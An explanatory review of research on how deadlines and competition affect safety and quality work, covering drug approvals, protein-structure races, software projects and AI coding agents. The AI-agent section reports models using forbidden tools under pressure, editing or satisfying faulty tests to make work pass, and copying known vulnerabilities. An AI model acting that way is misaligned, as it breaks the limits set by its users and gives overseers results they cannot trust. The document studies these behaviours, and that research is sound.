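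Real teams can also respond to time pressure in ways that a student in a laboratory can't. When the Firefox browser moved to rapid releases, the project reduced the scope of its regression tests, which check that new code hasn't broken old features, and hired contractors to do more of the testing. Laboratory experiments could therefore overstate the harm from time pressure, because a company can hire people or postpone a feature, or understate it, because a company can cancel a whole class of tests.

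The experiments give some support to the claim that people who spend somewhat less time on a review find somewhat fewer defects. In the Finnish results, people who spent about 30 percent less time found about 9 percent fewer defects. If something similar held in a company, shortening each review would do limited damage. But this ratio is not a reliable guide to what happens when a team skips the review altogether.

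### AI agents

AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks, now write a large share of new code, so their behaviour under pressure matters for software as well as for forecasts about AI. Researchers can also test them thousands of times at little cost.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models in simulated jobs in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Each job offered a safe tool and a forbidden one, and the instructions explained the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error. The researchers then sent up to twelve increasingly insistent messages. To apply time pressure, these messages drew on a scale of deadlines, from more than six months away to less than an hour away.

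On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of cases before any time-pressure messages arrived and in 46.4 percent by the end of them. The final rate ranged from 12.6 percent for OpenAI's o3 to 81.8 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. When the researchers asked, the models identified the tool as forbidden in more than 99 percent of cases, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the violations.

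Urgency can't account for the whole rise. A model had up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 156 by the end, and its safe option failed throughout. A model with a constant 5 percent chance of giving in at each of the 13 stages would give in during 49 percent of runs, even if the messages had no effect. A fair comparison would need runs of the same length with the same errors but neutral messages.

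The other kinds of pressure, including threats to the model and promises of more power, had much the same effect as time pressure. Their averages were between 42.8 and 49.0 percent, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to deadlines.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, report that agents gave up safety rules when following them made the task infeasible. In one of their scenarios, a rule bans flights but the user can't meet a deadline without flying. Here too the deadline comes with a second problem, since the agent has no permitted way to succeed. A hurried programmer, by contrast, can usually do the safety work and deliver late.

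Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a better controlled test of pressure, though not of time pressure, in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would count as accepted when every test passed. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the faulty one.

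Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of runs, Qwen in 69 percent and DeepSeek in 65 percent. In some runs, the researchers added a history of repeated failure or a threat of shutdown, but neither had an effect that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When they told the models in one added sentence that the specification took priority over the tests, cheating fell to zero in 280 runs across seven models.

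As with the passwords, a clear request had more effect than the researchers' other changes. The comparison is imperfect because the added sentence resolved a conflict between instructions, while the password request asked developers for extra work. Ozer and Nti included time pressure only in a separate set of written dilemmas, where the models, answering as themselves, chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers. Such answers are a poor guide to conduct, since GPT-5.6 Sol never endorsed a shortcut in the dilemmas.

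Asking for security may also work less well once a program has an insecure first version. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), researchers varied whether the existing code around an agent's task was secure. Insecure existing code made the agents' new code less secure, and a general reminder about security helped but did not remove the effect. The agents could identify the flaw in at least 64 percent of cases, yet still reproduced it. When asked why, they gave the style of the existing code as one of the main reasons. Flaws in a hurried first version could therefore spread to later code, even if that code is written without a deadline.

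## Drug approvals and scientific races as natural experiments

Researchers need records of real work in which the pressure varied to learn how deadlines and rivals affect people over months or years. US drug regulation is a case of pressure from a fixed deadline, and the race to work out the shapes of proteins is a case of pressure from rivals. Nobody assigned the pressure at random in either case, so researchers have to show that the hurried projects weren't simply the harder ones.

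### Review deadlines for new drugs

Before 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States, had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. The 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more staff, but in return it had to meet deadlines. It had six months to review "priority" drugs, which treat something that existing drugs treat badly or not at all, and 12 months for the rest, which was cut to 10 after 1997. It had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. A drug that had missed its deadline no longer counted towards the target, so reviewers had much less reason to hurry.

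Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), studied the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting for a decision. Under the six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and twelve times as high as in the eighth. In the seventh month, it was still nearly two thirds as high as in the sixth. Before 1992, approvals had been unusually rare in the sixth month. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved with it, though the new peak stood out less from the months that followed. That shift is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

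Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared the later outcomes of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those of drugs approved at other times. The 2012 study repeated the comparison with 337 drugs. The table gives the odds ratios from both studies, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals for 2012 are calculated from the published standard errors.

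| What happened later | 2008 study | 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| End of sales of a dosage form | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

A black-box warning is a prominent notice on a drug's label about a serious risk. The last row is weaker evidence about safety because companies often stop selling a particular tablet or dose when too few people buy it.

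An odds ratio of 3.3 means that the odds of an event are 3.3 times as high, which is close to 3.3 times as likely when the event is rare. If 4 percent of other drugs later received a black-box warning, the 2012 figure would imply that about 12 percent of drugs approved near a deadline did. Most drugs approved near a deadline would still have no new warning, so the timing of an approval would help in comparing groups of drugs but would be a poor guide to any one drug.

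The intervals are wide because few drugs run into serious trouble. With such small numbers, reclassifying a few drugs can also change the result a lot. If companies withdrew 7 of 100 drugs approved near a deadline and 3 of 200 others, the odds ratio would be 4.9. If two of the seven actually belonged in the other group, the ratio would fall to 2.1.

FDA officials Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple disputed the 2008 findings the same year, and Schick and colleagues published further evidence in 2017. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites both as reasons to doubt that the findings are robust. The 2012 study covered a longer period and used several statistical methods. Its results varied somewhat with the method, but drugs approved near a deadline did not do significantly better in any of its checks. It isn't an independent test, since the two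 samples must share many drugs. It also leaves the result on dosage forms in doubt.

### Were the hurried drugs harder to judge?

Reviewers might approve the easy drugs early and still be arguing about the hard ones when the deadline arrives. The hard drugs would cause more trouble later even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing drugs that were similar in other ways, such as the number of existing treatments for the same disease. They also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that reached the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and that comparison supported the main result.

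Comparisons of drugs approved before and after the 1992 Act also have a weakness, because the drugs changed as well as the deadlines. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, the average number of approvals under priority review more than doubled after the Act.

The calendar provides a better test, because December has no obvious connection with how hard a drug is to judge. Cohen and colleagues gathered approvals from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, and found that 18.6 percent came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries. These patterns don't match the official targets, since the FDA's reporting year, for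 example, ends in September.

Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported side effects, including more hospitalisations and deaths. Drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or the way they worked, and companies did not appear to time their applications for a December decision. The surge was larger in years when regulators had approved few drugs earlier on. Cohen and colleagues infer that regulators hurry to finish pending decisions before a natural break.

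Side-effect reports are an imperfect measure because a popular drug attracts more of them than an equally dangerous drug that few people take. The researchers adjusted for how widely drugs were used in part of the US data. The study still adds a good deal to the earlier ones, because reviewers seem to have hurried to meet dates even though missing them carried no formal penalty.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the last steps of a review suffer most. Reviewers usually settle the label at the end, which tells doctors which patients should avoid a drug and which dangers to watch for. In a 2003 survey by the inspector general of the US health department, FDA staff worried about a rush to finish labels. Committees of outside experts also advise the FDA late in a review, and they discussed the label at all 26 meetings in a sample from 2008. Drugs under the deadline system were less likely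 to go before such a committee than earlier drugs. Among drugs under the system, those approved close to the deadline also seemed less likely to go before one, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. Carpenter and colleagues say they did not test their explanation.

The incentives fit it, though. A missed deadline is immediately obvious and costs money, whereas a poor label may cause no visible harm for years. In that respect, a poor label resembles the hidden shortcuts in Austin's model.

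The deadlines may have been worthwhile despite the additional safety problems, because faster reviews help patients who would have died waiting for a drug, and neither study counts those patients. Cohen and colleagues estimate that hurried reviews before informal deadlines cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but add that haste could still be beneficial if regulators are normally too cautious. In that case, though, relaxing the standard all year would make more sense than relaxing it in December.

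### Racing to publish a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape, which drug designers often need to know. To find it, a structural biologist usually grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it, and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Spending a few more months on the crystal or the fit can make the model more accurate, but another laboratory may publish first.

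Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model two scientists with the same idea. Each decides how much to invest in getting the project started and, if she succeeds, how long to work before she publishes. She doesn't know whether her rival has started, or when. The finished work is worth

*P* × *Q*(*m*)

where *P* is the project's potential, meaning how much the field would value a perfect answer, and *Q*(*m*) is the quality reached after *m* months, which rises more and more slowly. The first to publish receives a share θ₁ of that value as credit and the second a smaller share θ₂. If she is indifferent between credit now and credit later, it follows that she should work another month as long as this raises quality by a larger proportion than

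*h*(θ₁ − θ₂) ÷ *E*

where *h* is the preemption risk the month adds, as in the earlier example of a company deciding when to release a product, and *E* is the share of the credit she can expect on average.

Potential does not appear in that expression, because it raises the value of quality and the value of coming first in the same proportion. However, scientists invest more in starting projects with high potential, which makes a rival more likely to be working on the same project and raises *h*. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their hastiest work on the most important problems.

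A scientist's haste depends on the risk she perceives. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) describes a survey in which Hill and Stein asked 877 structural biologists about losing such a race. The biologists put their chance of losing at 27 percent and expected to lose 59 percent of their citations if they did. The true figures were 3 percent and 21 percent. If a rival is equally likely to have started at any time up to a year before or after her, a scientist with the surveyed beliefs would stop once another month added less than 1.6 percent to the quality of her work. If she knew the true figures, she would continue until another month added only 0.05 percent. Exaggerated fear of a rival could therefore cause much of the haste.

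### Important proteins, poorer models

Hill and Stein tested these predictions with the Protein Data Bank, an archive where most journals require scientists to deposit their protein structures. The archive calculates or checks several measures of accuracy, such as how well the model fits data the scientist set aside while building it. These measures don't depend on the protein's importance, which is rare for measures of scientific work.

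The researchers kept only the first structure of each protein, which left 20,434 structures. They estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts known in advance, such as the protein's species and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

High-potential projects were about 60 percent more likely to end in a race than low-potential ones (roughly 10 percent against 6 percent). Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner than low-potential projects, which typically took 1.8 years. The quality of the resulting structures was also about 0.7 standard deviations lower, a drop that would move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile. The project times run from the X-ray session to the deposit, so they exclude growing the crystal, which often takes longer.

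The same lead scientist tended to produce poorer structures for high-potential projects than for her others, which suggests that the effect on quality isn't simply due to careless scientists preferring famous proteins. The difference in time was no longer statistically significant in that comparison. Adjusting for protein size, which predicts difficulty well, reduced the effect on quality by only about a tenth, so it doesn't seem to arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve.

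Publicly funded "structural genomics" groups provide a stronger check. Their mission was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and share the results. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. If important proteins were harder in ways the size measures missed, these groups should have struggled with them too.

The quality of the public groups' structures fell by about 0.26 standard deviations between low and high potential, compared with about 0.65 for other scientists. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, roughly 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate because the public groups sometimes published and may have cared a little about being first.

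The public groups were also much faster, averaging 0.6 years from X-ray session to deposit, compared with 1.7 for other scientists. Much of the gap is probably due to the time they saved on papers they didn't write, and their proteins were somewhat smaller. But they spent slightly longer on important proteins than on unimportant ones, while competing scientists spent less time on the important ones. So a short schedule need not mean poor work if people can slow down where accuracy matters most.

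One of Hill and Stein's results fits their account less well. Structures that ended in a race took about five months less than the others, but their quality was practically the same. Hill and Stein reply that an actual race is a poor measure of the threat scientists perceived while they worked. That is plausible, given how badly biologists judge this risk, but the case for competition then depends on indirect comparisons. One of these uses human proteins, which attract more rivals, probably because of their medical uses. The extra competition was associated with about two months less work and a drop in quality of 0.2 standard deviations. This estimate is valid only if human proteins don't differ in some other way that affects quality.

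### Which checks scientists would drop

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 active structural biologists. They asked each one to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others read that a rival was unlikely. The first group said they would finish in 11 months, and the second group said 17.

The biologists also said which of six checks, from repeating the main experiments to proofreading, they would do before submitting a paper. Those with a likely rival scored 3.4 percent lower on these checks overall, and between 5 and 10 percent lower on repeating the main experiments and running extra ones. Like the students in the Finnish experiment, they planned to reduce their time by much more than their checking. They also planned to cut the most demanding checks slightly more than the rest, perhaps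 because repeating an experiment takes much longer than proofreading a paper. This weakly supports the claim that hurried people cut some kinds of work disproportionately.

People describing an imaginary project may claim to be more careful than they are, and only about one in ten of the biologists contacted gave complete answers. In a larger version of the study with 8,237 researchers, competition shortened the planned work in every field and reduced checking in 10 of the 11 groups compared. Nine of those 10 reductions were statistically significant.

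### Paying for the work twice

Later scientists deposited better structures of many proteins. These closed about 75 percent of the gap between the quality of the first versions and the quality that Hill and Stein would have expected without competition. On average, an improved structure took 3.1 years to appear, and the best one took 4.1.

The repairs took a lot of work because a scientist who wants a more accurate structure usually has to grow a new crystal and start again. Hill and Stein contrast this with a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If its author had rushed to publish only half of it, someone else could have added the other half without repeating anything.

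To estimate the cost, they multiplied the number of repeat structures by the price of solving one. Their strict count included only the 18,963 repeats that brought a full improvement in quality, and their loose count included all 54,816. At $120,000 each, the estimated cost since 1971 is $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Varying the price from $80,000 to $160,000 widens the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

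The top of the range is probably too high, because scientists may solve a protein again for reasons unrelated to a poor first attempt. Even the strict count may include improvements that came from better equipment and would have happened anyway. But the estimate leaves out losses from the years when drug designers had only a poor structure to work with. By a common rule of thumb, drug design needs a structure with a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or better (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre). About 35 percent of the competing scientists' first structures missed that threshold.

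### A fixed date or a rival

A fixed deadline and a race against a rival are likely to damage different parts of a project. Suppose an engineering firm has promised to deliver a train braking system on 1 March. Its designers know from the start how long they have. If they overrun, the people who test the system and write its manual have less time, because they work last. A firm racing a rival doesn't know how long it has, so it has a reason to hurry from the first day, when it makes the design decisions that are hardest to reverse. Adding time to the schedule helps the first firm, but the second can't use extra time without letting its rival get closer.

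The drug studies therefore apply best to final checks, such as certification, release testing and written warnings. They provide little evidence about design, because an FDA reviewer receives a finished drug after years of trials. They cannot show whether haste harms safety work more than other work, since judging safety is a large part of a reviewer's job. An engineering team also has choices that a reviewer lacks, such as dropping a feature.

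Hill and Stein's results are closer to the case of a first version, because they cover only the first structure of each protein and the people in a hurry also did the work. But an inaccurate structure mostly wastes other scientists' time, and its author has no customers and faces no lawsuits. Winning also brought only a modest advantage, since the loser of a race kept most of the citations. If Anderson was right that software markets often leave one dominant firm, the gap in rewards between first and second is much larger there, and the model implies more haste.

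The protein data are also evidence that people in a hurry cut quality even where others can see it. Anyone can look up a structure's accuracy in the archive, yet accuracy still fell. Competing scientists may have thought that coming first would help their careers more than a good score. Publishing a measure of safety might likewise do little in a race unless buyers or regulators act on it.

Repair may be harder in engineering than in structural biology. Any laboratory could determine a protein's structure again, and other laboratories had good reason to try when the protein was important. Usually only the owner of a closed program can fix it, and if customers have already bought it, the owner may have less to gain from rebuilding it than a rival laboratory had from a better structure.

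Deadlines and races also call for different remedies. A single authority can relax a deadline, as the FDA began to do with its review deadlines in 2008, but easing a race requires rivals to agree. Structural biologists once had an informal rule that whoever first grew crystals of a protein could solve its structure without competition, which removed the reason to rush at the stage where care mattered most. The rule broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

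## Project records, surveys and research on technical debt

When time runs short, a software team can skip checks, but it can also drop a feature, work overtime, hire people or ship late. Company records and surveys show what working teams did and how their software turned out. But nobody varied the pressure on purpose, so the rushed projects may also have been the badly run ones.

### Nine studies against three

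Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers, 13 of which used company records or experiments to test statistically how time pressure affected speed or quality. By their count, nine found lower quality under pressure and three found the opposite.

Those totals make the evidence look clearer than it is. The three papers with the opposite result are also among the nine that found a drop in quality, because each measured quality in more than one way or looked at more than one kind of pressure. The opposite result was practically zero in two of the three, and the drop in quality could easily be due to chance in two of the nine.

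That leaves seven papers with a clear drop. Three report experiments. One, by Langer and colleagues, used company records but measured client satisfaction, which can fall for reasons other than faults. The review lists two contradictory results for another, by Nan and Harter. The case that hurried company projects contain more faults therefore rests mainly on the other two, both by Cataldo.

Cataldo (2010), in *Sources of errors in distributed development projects*, analysed 209 projects and counted the defects reported during integration and testing, when developers combine a program's parts and check that they work together. According to Kuutila and colleagues, the expected number of defects was 47.1 percent higher at the highest level of time pressure than at the lowest. Few projects are at either extreme, and if defects rise by the same proportion with each step up in time pressure, moving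 a quarter of the way up the range would add about 10 percent.

Cataldo measured pressure indirectly, using the standard deviation of the number of tasks a project completed each month, as Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions*. A team that finishes ten tasks every month scores zero, while one that finishes two, then four, then 24 scores high. The burst at the end could be a rush to meet a deadline, or it could follow two months of waiting for a supplier. A team that worked flat out every month to meet a hopeless schedule would score close to zero. The company also caught the defects in the study during testing, so it had a chance to fix them before release.

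In the other paper, Cataldo and Herbsleb studied 1,195 features of a product with 1.5 million lines of code. Each additional week spent on a feature was associated with a 0.8 percent lower likelihood that it would fail when developers combined it with the rest of the product. At that rate, losing a month would make a feature only about 3 percent more likely to fail. The true effect of time may be larger, because difficult features probably take longer and fail more often.

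Bad management could explain part of these results. Kuutila and colleagues conclude that time pressure usually comes from errors in estimating how long the work will take, and a manager who estimates badly may also plan the testing badly. Customers who keep changing their requirements also cause time pressure, and the changes themselves can introduce errors. The results could instead understate the effect of time pressure if companies give their most urgent projects to their best programmers.

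### The studies that found no effect

Hale and colleagues compared projects with expedited and normal schedules at one company and found no significant difference in defects. These projects corrected or extended existing software, so they are weak evidence about first versions. Agrawal and Chari found slightly more defects under schedule pressure, but the difference was well within the range expected by chance.

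Both studies took place in companies with formal processes. Hale's company had reached level 3, and Agrawal and Chari's projects level 5, on a five-level scale of how well an organisation defines and controls its processes. Such companies may insist on reviews and tests even when a project is late, which would explain why pressure made little difference there, but neither study tested this. Also, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

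Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, also found that schedule pressure had no significant effect on quality. They used an information technology company's records from 1984 to 1994 and measured pressure as the share of the team's estimated time that management had cut. They had expected no effect, and acknowledged that their sample was small, which makes a real effect easy to miss.

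The review reports contradictory results for *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time* (Nan and Harter, 2009). The review's text gives a correlation of +0.51 between schedule pressure and quality, which would mean that rushed projects turned out better, but its summary table lists them as worse.

A difference in units probably explains the contradiction. In 2003, Nan and colleagues measured quality as lines of code per defect, so a higher figure was better. The review's table gives the 2009 measure as defects divided by size, so a higher figure is worse. If Nan and Harter kept their earlier measure, the text is right and the rushed projects had fewer defects. The count of nine would not change, because tight budgets had an equally large correlation in the opposite direction.

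Both readings are weak evidence that pressure changes quality. The correlation doesn't account for project size or complexity. Nan and Harter were studying time and effort, and included quality only as a control variable.

Defect counts can also hide changes in severity. A study of the Firefox browser, cited in a 2017 review by Kuutila and colleagues, found that the number of bugs did not increase after the project moved to rapid releases, but there were more bugs that developers described as "showstoppers". A safety engineer would care more about the increase in showstoppers. Rapid releases are an imperfect example of deadline pressure, though, because a feature that isn't ready can wait for the next release.

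### Faster work, up to a point

The evidence on speed is more consistent. Kuutila and colleagues counted seven papers that found people under pressure worked faster or with less effort, two that found this was true only up to a point, and two that found people became less efficient. In one of the strongest results, Mukhopadhyay and Kekre found that schedule pressure reduced the effort spent on 58 projects in industrial process control.

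The two papers that found a turning point, both from Nan and Harter's research, report that performance rises and then falls as pressure increases, the inverted U described by the Yerkes-Dodson law. In the 2009 study, the pattern held for budgets but not for schedules. The Norwegian research laboratory Simula gives the thresholds in *Hva skjer når budsjett eller leveransedato presses?*, its summary of the study. Across 66 projects, cutting the budget by up to about 10 percent below the team's own estimate was associated with less effort and earlier delivery. Cuts of between 10 and 25 percent brought no further gain, and deeper cuts made projects less productive.

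Schedule cuts had no such turning point. According to Simula, Nan and Harter's explanation is that problems between customers and suppliers kept projects from benefiting from mild pressure, while good managers offset severe pressure, partly by adding people. If so, some teams with too little time got more help instead of doing less checking.

In the 2003 study, Nan and colleagues did find a turning point for schedules, but its location is improbable. They calculated that projects finished soonest when management cut the team's estimate by 55 percent, which would mean allowing four and a half months to a team that asked for ten. The teams may have padded their estimates heavily, or there may have been too few projects near the turning point to locate it. Either way, a manager elsewhere can't use the figure to decide how much pressure is safe.

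The inverted U in these studies describes speed. None of the 13 papers found that quality improved under mild pressure and then fell under severe pressure. If a moderately tight deadline speeds up a project, its manager therefore has no reason to assume that quality improved too.

The gain in speed may also be smaller than project records suggest. Most of the cost and simulation models that Kuutila and colleagues examined are based on the assumption that a compressed schedule increases total work, whereas most project records show less work. Both could be right if hurried teams leave faults for someone else to repair. Nan and colleagues, for example, counted effort only until the customer accepted the product, so their figures would omit any time the company spent on later repairs. Similarly, the capability trap in Repenning and Sterman's model takes effect only after an early rise in output.

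Skipping checks may not save time before release. Ebert and Jones observed that projects which remove defects more effectively tend to have shorter schedules, because a program with too many faults can't get through testing. Safety work that removes faults which would stop a program from working can therefore save as much time as it takes, within the original deadline. That is less likely for work on a security flaw that ordinary tests would never reveal.

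### Which work teams drop

Surveys and interviews give a better idea of what hurried teams stop doing. In one survey that Kuutila and colleagues describe, 75 percent of 226 respondents named time pressure as an obstacle to software reviews, making it the most common obstacle named. In another, lack of time or money was the most common reason for not documenting why designers had made their choices.

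Developers interviewed by Cao and colleagues said that under schedule pressure they did less unit testing, which checks one small piece of a program at a time. They also largely ignored refactoring, which means tidying working code to make it easier to change. In another study, developers nearing a release stopped programming in pairs and worked alone to get more done. At one company that had brought users into its development process, time pressure cut off contact between users and developers.

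Testing is especially vulnerable to deadline pressure because it comes last. *Why Good Developers Write Bad Code* (Lavallée and Robillard, 2015) describes an example at a large telecommunications company, where an observer attended 36 weekly meetings of a team rebuilding the company's software for managing work orders. The team needed a separate copy of the system for testing, which took weeks to set up and then didn't match what the developers had asked for. By the time it worked, most of the team's allotted time had gone, and another team took it over.

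Verner and colleagues linked such losses to project failure. Kuutila and colleagues report that in six of eight projects, an over-ambitious delivery date led the team to omit quality checks, and the project then failed. The sequence is plausible, but the evidence again comes only from failed projects.

A case study at a different telecommunications company identified time pressure as the root cause of 40 percent of defects. The share was 70 percent for defects involving faulty or inefficient algorithms and 17 percent for those involving missing or wrong functions. This fits Mäntylä and colleagues' suggestion that haste does the most harm to tasks with a right or wrong answer. However, the percentages depend on someone's judgement after the event.

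In a survey by Nugroho and Chaudron on why finished code departs from its design, however, respondents rated meeting a deadline as the least important of the reasons offered. They put more weight on designs that were impractical, incomplete or didn't meet the requirements. In 27 percent of the answers, deadlines never caused a departure.

### Is safety work cut more than other work?

Most of these surveys can't settle that question because they cover only one practice. Someone who says that time pressure gets in the way of reviews might say the same about building features, if asked. The dropped work also isn't all safety work. Reviews and unit tests are, but refactoring mainly helps the next programmer, and consulting users often makes a product more useful without making it safer. Hurried teams may be dropping whatever the customer won't miss at delivery, whether or not it affects safety.

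Few researchers have studied the matter directly. *Omission of Quality Software Development Practices*, a systematic review that examined 4,838 search results, found only a small number of studies on why software professionals knowingly skip recommended practices. Those studies mostly explain the omissions as decisions made under limited resources or market pressure. The review calls for research on what triggers the omissions and what harm they cause, which anyone forecasting the loss of safety work would need to know.

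Two surveys by the Cutter Consortium, a consultancy, come closer to a comparison by asking what companies do when a project runs into schedule problems. Bennatan (2008), who led both, reports that in 2002 the most common response was overtime, followed by a later delivery date, more staff, fewer features and, last, lower quality, for example through less testing. By 2008, a later date and fewer features had become the two most common responses.

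In the 2002 ranking, companies said they gave up features more often than quality, which seems to contradict the idea that safety work goes first. But the surveys measured how often companies used each response, not how much they cut. For example, a company could drop one minor feature from most projects and half of the tests from a few.

The answers may also omit the most important cuts. Managers and customers know when a delivery date moves or a feature is removed, but a programmer can skip a test without telling anyone. Austin's model of hidden shortcuts predicts that managers would underreport such hidden cuts. An experiment by Park and colleagues provides some evidence against that prediction, because people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news.

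Deadlines sometimes protect safety work. A week before the telecommunications team was due to start acceptance testing, the staff who would operate the system asked for a new feature that needed major changes. The team persuaded senior managers that it could not test the change properly in time, and postponed the feature to a possible later project. Lavallée and Robillard interpret this as a team defending its scope to avoid missing its deadline. The deadline gave the developers a reason to refuse work that would have made the release riskier.

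The same project also gave up some protective work. Late in development, the team discovered functions it had overlooked in thousands of pages of old documentation. One was a backup interface for when staff couldn't reach the main server. The team had missed it because operators rarely used it, and with little time left to add it, they planned only a bare-bones version.

To settle the question, a researcher would need each project's original plan, with the hours set aside for features and for checks, and a record of what the team did. If, for example, hurried projects delivered 90 percent of their planned features but carried out 60 percent of their planned tests, while unhurried projects managed 95 percent of both, that would be good evidence that pressure reduces safety work more than feature work.

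### Twelve patches for one fault

Some of the work that hurried teams skip returns later as technical debt, the extra work that a shortcut creates. In one unusually clear example, a software component that the telecommunications company got from outside badly needed repair. A proper fix would take about 20 person-days and require a formal change request, which the company would have to pay for. A team could instead spend about five person-days writing a "wrapper", a small program that converts the component's data into the form the team needs.

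Lavallée and Robillard found that the component had about 12 wrappers, so at least 12 teams had made the same choice. Each team saved 15 person-days by writing a wrapper instead of fixing the component. Together they spent about 60 person-days, three times what the proper fix would have taken, and the fault was still there. Four wrappers took as much work as the fix would have. The developers said, "Eventually, one team will need to bear the cost of fixing this." But the next team would also save 15 days by writing another wrapper, so waiting for a volunteer was unlikely to work.

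This is underinvestment within a single company. A team that repaired the component would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with every later team. Deadlines make the problem worse because a team can spare five days more easily than 20. The developers told Lavallée and Robillard that deadlines worried them more than budgets did. Still, a longer schedule might not have changed their choice, since the fix would still have cost the team that ordered it more than the alternative.

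Researchers rarely know how many person-days of extra work a shortcut caused, so they have to estimate technical debt in other ways. One way is to scan the code for poor practice with a program such as SonarQube, as Edbert and colleagues did. But a scan like this could miss the debt in having 12 wrappers if each one is well written.

Programmers sometimes admit to a shortcut in a comment beside the code, such as "temporary hack, replace after launch". Researchers can track these comments through later versions to see when a shortcut appeared and roughly how long it lasted. The comments also help distinguish deliberate shortcuts from mistakes. The method misses shortcuts that nobody admits to, and someone may delete a comment without repairing the code.

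Researchers can use surveys to ask people why they took on technical debt and whether they removed it, but respondents have a stake in the explanation. A programmer may prefer blaming a lack of time to admitting that nobody on the team knew a better design.

Deadline pressure can delay the repayment of technical debt as well as create it. Programmers usually repay debt by refactoring, which Cao's interviewees said was among the work they ignored under schedule pressure. If every release has a tight deadline, they may never repay it. Lavallée and Robillard describe a 1998 case study by Jaktman of a company that put its marketing department in charge of software development and gave quality work a low priority. The company ended up with duplicated code and many errors, and maintenance problems then prevented it from releasing new products quickly.

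Security debt is harder to trace to a deadline. The telecommunications company planned to test for security flaws, but its contracts with some outside suppliers did not allow it to attack their systems. Renegotiating the contracts delayed the testing until very late. A quick, superficial test then found more than 350 vulnerabilities in one supplier's library, which the company was already using in live systems.

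The flaws were not security debt until that test, because the company didn't know about them. After the test, they were debt for as long as the company left them in place. The company found them late mostly because the contract had been written without testing in mind. Similarly, developers in the password experiments left out protection that the client hadn't requested. More time at the end of the project would have helped only if the suppliers had also agreed to the tests.

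*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* reports that AI agents copy flaws. This could also add to security debt even when nobody is hurrying, because each copy is one more place to repair.

The telecommunications developers said they would add some of the overlooked functions in a future update. The observations ended in November 2014, a month before the project did, so they can't show whether the developers ever released that update.

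## Vulnerability records and whether first versions are weaker

If a hurried team skimps on safety work in a first version, the resulting flaws may take years to be found. Project records usually end too soon to include them, but public vulnerability databases cover a long enough period. In open-source programs, researchers can often trace a flaw to the version that introduced it, and they have used this to study whether early code is worse than later code and whether repairs make a program safer. The answers depend heavily on how hard people were looking for flaws.

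### Old code in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) traced 140 vulnerabilities reported in it over seven and a half years and fifteen versions, from 2.3 to 3.7. Of these, 87 (62 percent) were foundational, meaning they were already present in version 2.3, the earliest the study examined.

The early code's share of the flaws should be compared with its share of the system. At least 61 percent of the lines in version 3.7 had not changed since version 2.3, so if flaws were spread evenly, those lines would contain about 61 percent of them. Even this comparison makes the old code look slightly worse than it should, because old code made up an average of 74 percent of the system across the fifteen versions.

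Comparing each version's code over the same amount of time is fairer. Within four years of version 2.3's release, people had reported 59 flaws in its 10.1 million lines, or 5.8 per million. The code that developers added or changed in the next seven versions had 36 reported flaws in 5.8 million lines after four years, or 6.2 per million. The study counted some renamed old files as new code, so the true rate for new code is probably higher.

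Individual versions varied much more, from no flaws in the new code of version 2.8 to 21 per million new lines in version 2.4. Version 2.4 introduced the encryption library OpenSSL, and vulnerability researchers pay special attention to security software.

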